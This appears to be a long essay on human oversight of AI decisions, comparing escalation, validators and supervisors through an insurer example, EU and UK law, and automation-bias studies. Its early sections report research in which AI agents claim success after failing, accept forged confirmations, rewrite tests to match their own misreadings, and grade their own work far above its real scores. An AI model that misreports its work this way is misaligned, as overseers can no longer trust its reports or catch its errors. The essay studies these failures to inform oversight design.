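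Agents have the same difficulty when a website or tool stops working as usual. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten imitation websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. The models tried each task first on the normal site and then with six kinds of disturbance. In the most difficult one, certain buttons needed a double click, with no notice on the page. The agents passed an average of 54% of the checkpoints on the normal sites and 26% with this hidden change. Graduate students passed all of them in both conditions.

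The agents' claims of success fell much less than their actual successes. They overclaimed even on the normal sites, and when the rules for clicking changed, claims outnumbered successes by up to 5.3 to 1. There was often evidence that something was wrong. With the hidden change, agents took the same action at least twice in a row in 96% of runs, and one agent repeated an action 92 times.

In other cases the agent sees the warning signs only if it looks for them. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that had to return an item to a shop. The researchers forged the site's confirmation message, and the agent declared the task finished without opening the order to check its status. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose past experience of a tool was out of date. In 184 of one set of 350 runs, agents used the old method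 without reading the result back, and 183 of those runs failed. In another 97, they used the old method but read the result back, and 94 of those succeeded. Of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, 347 ended with a message that the task was done.

### Stable mistakes and misread instructions

Comparing repeated samples exposes random mistakes, because they tend to differ between runs. A systematic mistake, such as reading the burst pipe as seepage, recurs in nearly every run, so taking more samples doesn't expose it. Most of the 125 errors above DeepMind's cut-off are presumably systematic, since the same wrong rating appeared in well over half of the samples each time.

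Asking several models is at best a partial remedy, because they can make the same mistake. Before any work began on a task, Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether the work would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

A model can also misread what the user wants and then do the wrong task well. Zeng and colleagues found that agents usually stopped once all the tests they had been given, or had written themselves, passed. An agent's own tests are based on its reading of the instructions, so they don't expose a misreading. In one project, an agent building a mail server wrote a test that reversed two parts of a command, then changed the server to match, even though the official specification was in its folder. In successful runs, agents more often compared their work with something independent, such as an outside test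 suite or the original program's behaviour.

Telling an agent to check its work may do little about this. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied how strongly the prompt asked for verification in a set of scientific tasks. The share of runs that compared the answer with a reference was 19% when the prompt didn't ask for verification, and only 22% when it told the agent not to submit without convincing evidence. About three-quarters of runs checked only the format. When the researchers added a tool that scored the answer against the correct solution, the share of runs that compared the answer with a reference roughly tripled. An insurer can't supply such a tool for new claims, because nobody knows the correct decision in advance, but it could supply a partial substitute, such as the plumber's report.

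### Missing information and unreported problems

Sometimes the information supplied is not enough for anyone to complete the task correctly, and the system guesses the rest. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races, with no definition of "quick". The agents could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a detail if asked about it.

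Four models released by early 2026 asked about between 14% and 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and between 24% and 36% of those in the programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best on the database tasks, solved 91% of them in three attempts when it had complete instructions and 39% when it had to ask. Many gaps became apparent only after the model had started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not open the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A single check for missing information at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

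The information may also be available but hard to find. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put 41 financial questions to six models three times each, first with only the relevant documents and then with those documents among many others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 85% to 68%, and it gave all its wrong answers while it could still have searched further. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, but it gave about a fifth of its answers after using up its search allowance, and only 44% of those were right, compared with 88% of the rest. These figures imply that a rule sending those answers to a person would have caught about 14 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26 errors without using its stated confidence, but none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Sánchez found that some conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded, so these figures are approximate.

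The last cause is that the system detects a problem but doesn't tell the person. In one run that Zeng and colleagues examined, an agent's program returned "not a number" where the documentation called for zero. The agent noticed, accepted the result because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In another, the agent's own checking tool flagged 11 functions, but the agent judged them acceptable.

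A model's report on its own work can also understate the problem. *AgentTime* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 grade their own attempts at rebuilding existing programs. On one program, both reported that the work had gone badly but gave themselves about 70%, when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%. If an office escalated only work that the model graded below 60%, neither attempt would have reached a person.

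### Would better calibration close the gap?

One reply is that these errors will become rarer as models get better at judging their own confidence, and there is evidence for this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The gap was about 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 for the later Claude Opus 4.6. Developers can also train models to escalate better. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ greatly in how sure they must be before they act alone, with a 38-point difference between two versions of GPT-5. When the researchers stated the costs of errors and reviews and let the models reason at length, the decisions came close to optimal, and further training improved them more. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to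 the other.

Progress on long tasks is less even. In *AgentTime*, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its work, sometimes scoring itself in the mid-90s on runs that earned less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own work by more than 10 points. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks before starting, and even the best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 to 15 points.

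Calibration is also different from separation, and escalation needs both. A model that is right 35% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.35 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers a person should see. Something close to this happened when Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's scores to match its real success rate. The average gap between score and accuracy shrank from 0.42 to 0.01, but separation stayed at 0.58 because this kind of rescaling keeps the scores in the same order. A high cut-off on the rescaled scores would send nearly every answer to a person, so no error would go unflagged, but the automation would save no work.

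Rescaling helps more where the scores already contain some information. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving each of 100 open problems in geometry. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher scores to the problems it went on to solve (separation was 0.714). *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that can ask for clarification. Their scores are useful for ranking cases, but somebody has to rescale them before treating them as probabilities.

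Better confidence scores would probably help most with problems that a system detects but doesn't report, since the evidence is already in its records. They could also reduce errors from missing information, as long as something in the task shows that a detail is missing. Random mistakes already show up as disagreement between samples.

The other causes would largely remain. If a model has misread its instructions, its work will still match its reading of them. An agent that doesn't check further can't tell a forged confirmation from a real one. Calibration can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, because developers measure it on past cases. More evidence would help in all of these cases, but the confidence score can't provide it.

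Even a perfectly calibrated system will leave some errors unflagged if it acts when it is less than certain. Suppose the insurer's scores become perfectly calibrated and the 850 automatic decisions have an average score of 0.976. About 2.4% of them, or 20 a week, will still be wrong. The insurer will know how many wrong letters to expect, but not which ones.

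## What do validators and supervisors do that escalation does not?

Validators and supervisors can find errors in cases that the AI does not escalate, so each could prevent or correct some of the 20 wrong letters that the insurer sends every week when escalation is the only oversight.

At the insurer, a validator would open the form, the policy and the photographs, compare them with the AI's provisional decision, and release the letter or change the decision. A supervisor would review weekly totals, complaints and a few individual files, and could change the cut-off, take a type of claim away from the AI or switch the system off.

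| | What the person sees | When they act | What they can change | Unflagged errors within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster, escalation only | Claims the AI passes on | Before the letter goes out | Those claims | None |
| Validator | Every decision and its evidence | Before the letter goes out | That decision | Any that the file exposes |
| Supervisor | Totals, complaints, some files | Usually after letters go out | The system and its rules | Those that form a pattern or that somebody reports |

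Other writers use different names for these roles. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use "overseer" for anyone who monitors an AI system and can intervene, which includes both validators and supervisors. Baum and Laux's "human overseer" is closer to the supervisor.

### The insurer's week under each arrangement

Escalation alone leaves the insurer with 26 wrong decisions a week, 20 of them unflagged errors. Suppose a validator also checks the 850 automatic decisions. The validator corrects 60% of the unflagged errors but changes 1% of the AI's correct decisions to wrong ones. That removes 12 errors and adds about 8, so the weekly total falls only from 26 to 22. If the wrong-override rate were 1.5%, the validator would do slightly more harm than good. The checks cost 4,250 a week, at 5 per claim, so on these figures they save money only if a wrong decision costs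 more than ten times the 100 assumed so far.

A supervisor works more slowly. Suppose that 5 of the 20 unflagged errors each week are burst pipes that the AI mistakes for seepage, so it refuses 30 claims a week for seepage instead of about 25. The supervisor expects 25, based on earlier years. A single week with 30 could easily be chance, but 240 refusals in eight weeks, instead of the expected 200, are harder to explain that way. The supervisor opens some of the files, finds the misread photographs and sends all future seepage refusals to the adjuster.

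| Arrangement | Claims a person reads each week | Wrong decisions each week |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation only | 150 | 26 |
| Validation of every decision | 1,000 | about 22 |
| Supervision, first eight weeks | 150, plus a few files | 26 |
| Supervision, after the change | 180 | about 22 |

The supervisor eventually achieves the same reduction as the validator with 30 extra claims a week instead of 850. But by then 40 customers have received wrong refusals, which the insurer has to find and reverse. The method also works only because those 5 errors have a common cause. The other 15 errors have unrelated causes and barely affect the totals, whereas a validator can catch an error that happens only once.

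Some problems are visible only to a supervisor. Each refusal in a poor district may look defensible when a validator reads it, even if the AI refuses claims there twice as often as similar claims elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues cite the fairness of decisions across groups as one thing people must monitor over many cases.

Validators and supervisors can both miss errors. A validator who checks only what the AI produced can miss what it left out, such as the signatures that Malmqvist and Barber's planning software failed to list. A forged invoice can deceive the validator as well as the AI. A supervisor who relies on complaints will hear about few wrong payments.

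### Aims and layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, developed their framework after a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation must name and train people, and judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They list three aims, each more demanding than the last.

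The least demanding aim is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Escalation-only oversight is meant to achieve only this. Error detection requires people to recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them, so somebody has to look at outputs that the AI does not escalate. The most demanding aim is synergy, in which people override the AI when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, often enough that the two together do better than either would alone. The insurer's validator achieves error detection, but the 8 wrong overrides cancel most of the benefit.

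The framework also divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people can halt or change a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, they look at results over days or weeks and retrain the AI or redesign the work around it. In the compliance layer, they enforce laws and contracts.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, which is real-time oversight. A clinical safety officer reviews trends in missed bleeds and false alarms, and a committee may then restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. A compliance officer can use patients' reports to require the hospital to have the model retrained. These layers of oversight depend on one another, since the safety officer may learn of a new kind of mistake only because radiologists report their corrections.

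A validator works in the real-time layer. A supervisor can work there too, by watching decisions as they happen, but the insurer's supervisor works in the systemic layer. One person can hold roles in several layers. For example, a radiologist does the original task when using the AI for a diagnosis, oversees one output when overriding the AI, and informs the systemic layer when reporting the fault.

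### Conditions for effective oversight

Having someone in the right position is not enough for effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions.

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
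- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention as well as freedom to act.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

Under escalation alone, the insurer's adjuster has no epistemic access to the 850 automatic decisions, and so cannot in practice use any power over them. Validation gives the adjuster that access, but the other three conditions can still fail.

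Human overseers can have causal power on paper but not in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes a Polish system that sorted jobseekers into three categories for support. Employment advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

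Self-control can fail without any misconduct. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. An employer's incentives can also undermine a supervisor's intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to demand repayments from recipients, staff were responsible for reviewing the debt notices. The EDPS reports that performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and that many staff processed them without proper review.

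Sterz and colleagues suggest that a duty to explain their decisions may make reviewers more careful. But if reviewers have to file a report each time they override the system, they may stop overriding it when they can't easily put their doubts into words. An insurer could avoid this by asking reviewers to explain approvals as well as overrides, at least in a sample of cases.

The four conditions are broad, and Sterz and colleagues accept that how much of each is enough depends on the setting. The conditions are more useful for finding out why an oversight arrangement is failing than for predicting how many errors it will catch.

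### Why the validator needs independent evidence

A validator adds little if their judgement comes from the AI they are checking. Suppose a validator working alone would misjudge 10% of claims. If those mistakes were independent of the AI's, the validator would miss about 2 of the AI's 20 unflagged errors. If the validator relied on the AI's summary of each photograph, the two would tend to make the same mistakes, and the validator could miss nearly all 20. The 60% catch rate used above lies between these extremes.

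Baum and Laux describe the difference as one between complementary and hybrid intelligence. In a complementary arrangement, the person and the AI each form a judgement, and the two are then combined. A radiologist works this way when reading a mammogram and the patient's history while also considering the areas the AI has marked. In a hybrid arrangement, the AI's representations are part of the person's own judgement. For example, a surgeon may wear an augmented-reality display that shows tissue boundaries over the patient's body, and could not form the same judgement without it.

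The proposed test for a validator is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement independently. A validator who looks at the burst-pipe photograph passes. One who reads only the summary, "gradual seepage, excluded under the policy", fails because the summary already contains the misreading. That validator could check the policy, agree that it excludes seepage and approve a wrong refusal without any mistake in reasoning.

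Dependence can also develop slowly. Baum and Laux imagine an intensive care doctor who has long worked with an AI that warns of deteriorating patients. The doctor gradually learns to see danger as the AI does, and continues to do so even when overriding the AI. This may make the doctor better at ordinary cases, but it also makes the doctor less likely to notice a dangerous pattern that the AI always misses.

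Baum and Laux ask only that a validator's judgement be at least partly independent. A validator who ignored the AI entirely would repeat its work and could make the results worse. In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, people would have done more harm than good by ignoring the AI on sentences where it was confident. The validator needs independent access to the evidence and a good reason in it for each override.

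A person who both runs a process and oversees it has a harder time being independent. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who must choose the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper. Where nobody else can do the job, Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer.

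### What the person is able to correct

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much a person's answers can affect the result. It borrows the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person, and a question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs.

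In trivial monitoring, the program sends no real queries to the person, who can only let it continue or stop it. In endpoint action, it sends exactly one query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In involved interaction, it sends more than one, possibly with no fixed limit, and continues working between them. In the paper's mathematical terms, these correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction, respectively.

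In a route planner, trivial monitoring means the driver accepts or rejects a single route. With endpoint action, the driver chooses from several. With involved interaction, the driver also answers questions while the program plans the route, such as whether speed matters more than fuel. In principle, the program could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with one final menu, but the menu would need 2²⁰ entries, or about a million.

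In the burst pipe case, someone limited to trivial monitoring could block the refusal but not pay the claim. An endpoint reviewer could replace the refusal with a payment, but might not see how the AI had reached it. With involved interaction, the AI could ask, before applying the policy, whether the stain came from a slow leak. The person could then correct the misreading and everything that follows from it. One advantage of stopping a process is that the person only has to recognise that something is wrong, whereas to supply the right answer they have to be able to do the task.

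Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it reveals more of the process and gives people more influence. But a system's class in their scheme is not enough to tell whether anyone will see an unflagged error. An escalated claim and a validated claim can both be endpoint actions, and they deliberately treat a person's uninvited intervention the same as a response the machine requested. If the AI requests input on a photograph only when its confidence is low, involved interaction can miss unflagged errors just as escalation does. To prevent this, the insurer would have to require that input for every water-damage claim, whatever the confidence score.

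### Which role does the EU's AI Act expect?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers certain uses in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, among others. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people with that task must be able to:

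- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this describes a supervisor. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg compares the oversight the Act requires with other forms of human involvement. People may approve outputs, monitor all of them or a sample, or examine a decision after someone contests it. The Act covers only some of these activities, because it concerns oversight by someone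 who can intervene while the system is in use. The provider decides which measures are suitable, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Escalation alone would probably not meet the article's requirements for a high-risk system. An adjuster who sees only the deferred claims can't detect unexpected performance among the rest, or override a decision they don't know about. A company might reply that the adjuster could open any file on request, and the words "appropriate and proportionate" leave room for that argument. But the article requires people who can detect anomalies, and under escalation alone they depend on the AI to report its own anomalies.

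The list has gaps for validators too. Sterz and colleagues point out that it mentions the system's output but not its input, although understanding the input can be just as important. An insurer could train a validator to interpret a score of 0.98 and never show them the photograph.

It is also unclear how a regulator would check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight performs. The choice matters for escalation because a company with a trained adjuster and a stop button could do well on a checklist but catch none of the errors that a tester planted among the high-scoring claims.

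The Act does require validators for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in footage of a crowd. Regardless of the system's confidence, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 in the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) says this is because a wrong match has serious consequences. The recital allows the person operating the system to be one of the two.

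This check has two limits. It applies only to matches, so the reviewers have nothing to verify when the system fails to recognise someone. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Article 14 does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to what the Council of the EU's *Timeline* calls stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public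 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The insurer's claims system would probably not count as high-risk even then, because the only insurance uses on the Act's list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Data protection law is more likely to affect the insurer, and it already applies. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

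An insurer in the EU that used escalation alone would therefore have to consider each claim separately. The adjuster's work on the 150 deferred claims doesn't make the other 850 decisions any less automated. If refusing the burst-pipe claim has a significant effect, the insurer needs an exception, and the customer can ask for a person to review the refusal. That review can correct the error afterwards, but only if the customer notices it and objects.

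A human signature at the end may not take a decision outside Article 22 either. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. It argued that the banks made the decisions and SCHUFA only supplied a number. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Chiodo and colleagues regard this as an endpoint action that had become trivial monitoring. By similar reasoning, a validator who almost always follows the insurer's AI might not count as meaningful human involvement, although a court would have to look at the facts.

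Baum and Laux think the wording of Article 22 encourages the wrong test, which is whether a person took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 narrow the difference by requiring more than a token gesture from the reviewer, who should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

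The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and put the word "meaningful" into the law itself. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. But the Act also relaxed the general restriction on such decisions, keeping the strictest limits for sensitive data such as health records. For most other significant decisions, an organisation may automate fully if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British insurer that provided these safeguards could probably use escalation alone for home claims, but a person would then see unflagged errors mainly when customers complained.

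The EDPS paper addresses escalation more directly than any of these laws, although it offers practical advice and says it does not interpret the law. One common assumption it calls flawed is that systems will hand over atypical cases to people. A system may not recognise the limits of its ability, and even when it detects high uncertainty, it may have no way to pass the case on. The paper still recommends confidence scores and automatic handovers, but as safeguards within a wider arrangement.

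It is equally critical of passive approval, and cites the term "quasi-automation" for decisions people formally make but largely base on a machine's recommendation. Its example is a tool that Durham police in England used from 2017 to classify suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on such recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone, and to arrange effective oversight on that basis.

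### Blame without control

A person without real power can still be useful to a company, which can blame them when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

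Chiodo and colleagues apply the idea to a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when it detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. For the next 4.1 seconds it misclassified her, partly because its software did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about the limit of human reaction time.

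The warning was useless as escalation. But the employee was also a supervisor, who could have braked without a warning. The employee had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone. Chiodo and colleagues report that criminal and civil liability fell on the employee, despite the flaws in the technology and Uber's poor safety culture.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing a risk. These conditions help divide responsibility between the employee and Uber. The employee had a working brake and a view of the road, so some responsibility seems fair. But long, uneventful monitoring weakens attention in almost anyone, and Uber designed the job. The EDPS likewise advises investigators to ask why the arrangement allowed a person to miss the danger before asking why that person failed to stop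 it.

Greater human involvement can make responsibility harder to assign. Chiodo and colleagues note that when a person and an AI exchange many questions and answers, the record shows more of how they reached the result, but it may be impossible to tell which contribution caused the harm. As a possible model, they point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. In 2006 the House of Lords divided liability among employers by their share of the exposure, since nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. Parliament reversed that division for mesothelioma the same year so that victims could claim full compensation from any responsible employer. Parliament's rule would be better for people harmed by an AI system, because they wouldn't have to work out whether the developer, the deployer or the reviewer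 was at fault.

Under escalation alone, it would be unfair to blame the insurer's adjuster for the 20 unflagged errors, because the adjuster never saw them. As a validator, the same adjuster would be answerable for every letter. In a 40-hour week, an adjuster with 150 claims has 16 minutes for each, while a validator with 1,000 claims has less than two and a half minutes.

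## Can people catch errors that nobody has flagged?

The insurer's validator was assumed to catch 60% of the unflagged errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions. The most serious objection to validators is that real ones may do much worse. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions and overlook things that rarely happen. When an AI is usually right, people have reason to trust it and its errors are rare, so validators may miss them.

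### The break-even condition

Suppose a share *u* of the unflagged outputs is wrong. A validator reads them all, with a catch rate of *v* and a wrong-override rate of *f*, and corrects every error they catch. Review then repairs a share *u* × *v* of the outputs and spoils a share (1 − *u*) × *f*. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review improves accuracy only if

*u* × *v* > (1 − *u*) × *f*, which is the same as *f* < *u* × *v* / (1 − *u*).

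In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, the AI was wrong about 7.6% of the sentences above the cut-off, or 76 in every 1,000. A validator who caught 60% of those errors would fix about 46 of them. Review would then do net harm if the validator also changed more than about 46 of the AI's 924 correct judgements to wrong ones. To avoid that, *f* would have to stay below 0.076 × 0.6 / 0.924, or about 5%.

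The limit on *f* shrinks quickly as the AI improves:

| Share of unflagged outputs that are wrong | Highest tolerable *f* if *v* is 30% | If *v* is 60% | If *v* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 7.6% (DeepMind) | 2.5% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| 2.4% (the insurer) | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.45% |

A validator who approves everything has a *v* and an *f* of zero. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but the insurer pays the validator's salary and may believe that somebody is checking.

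The two mistakes rarely cost the same. If a missed error costs *E* and a wrong override costs *W*, review reduces harm when

*u* × *v* × *E* > (1 − *u*) × *f* × *W*,

so the limit on *f* is multiplied by *E* / *W*. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a wrong override, DeepMind's limit rises from 4.9% to 49%. A hospital that screens head scans for bleeding may be in something like this position, because a missed bleed can kill and a false alarm usually means a second look. Where a wrong override costs twice as much as a missed error, the limit falls to about 2.5%.

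Each review also costs *R* in the validator's time, so the left side has to exceed the right by more than *R*. At the insurer, catching errors saves only 1.4 per claim on average, while a review costs 5, so reviewing every claim would lose money even if the validator never overrode a correct decision. Reviewing every claim would save money overall if a missed error cost more than about 420 and a wrong override still cost 100.

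### People and AI together

Most experiments report only the accuracy of the person and the AI together, which combines *v* and *f*. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest collection of such experiments, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

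| Performance of people and AI together | *g* |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, on tasks where people choose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, on tasks where people create something | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

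In more than 95% of the systems that combined a person with an AI, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which is close to a validator's job. When the AI was better at the task than the person, adding the person made results worse, on average, than the AI's alone. Showing the person the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, who gave people several tasks, with the same interface and an AI that was equally accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

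These totals put bounds on the quantities in the break-even condition. With the birds, accuracy rose 17 points above the AI's, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, a catch rate of at least 63%. With the hotel reviews, accuracy fell 4 points below the AI's, so people must have changed at least 4 of every 73 correct answers to wrong ones, or more than 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both results.

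Nearly all of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Without eight outliers, the shortfall was 0.20. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the agreement with the earlier manual analysis is reassuring.

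Both averages combine experiments with widely varying results, and they count all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth keeping people in the process even where the AI is more accurate overall, if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes. In the break-even condition, that is the case where *E* is much larger than *W*.

### Experts who follow a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested whether automation bias is limited to beginners. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Next to each mammogram was a category that was presented as an AI's suggestion but had been chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

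| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Overall, if 12 in 40 suggestions are wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

All three groups did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, and by this calculation only the very experienced group (just five people) did better than that, by about one percentage point.

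For that group, *v* was about 45% and *f* about 18%. A reviewer with those rates would break even with an AI that is wrong 30% of the time. If the AI were wrong 7.6% of the time, *f* would have to be below 4% for the reviewer to break even.

The experiment probably makes review look worse than it is in a clinic, because moving a mammogram by one category doesn't always change what happens to the patient. The radiologists also had suggestions throughout, so the results can't show how many of the 12 they would have misread without them.

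*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes that comparison for a different task. Nine readers examined 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with an AI's markings and once without. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The most experienced readers were fully protected in this study but only partly in Dratsch's. Both studies are small, and I would be surprised if either study's figures held at another hospital.

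Trials on real patients are more encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (José Daniel Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI in diagnosis, including a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and both groups cleared the same share of healthy women, 98.5%. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it shows that the AI helped the radiologists but not how much the radiologists added to the AI.

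Doctors using language models seem to make both of a validator's mistakes, failing to use good advice and following bad advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm from reliance on AI as weaker than the evidence of benefit in screening, because the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs.

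### Rare errors

Even a validator with no bias towards the AI has to stay alert for rare errors. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a little like X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when a tenth of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

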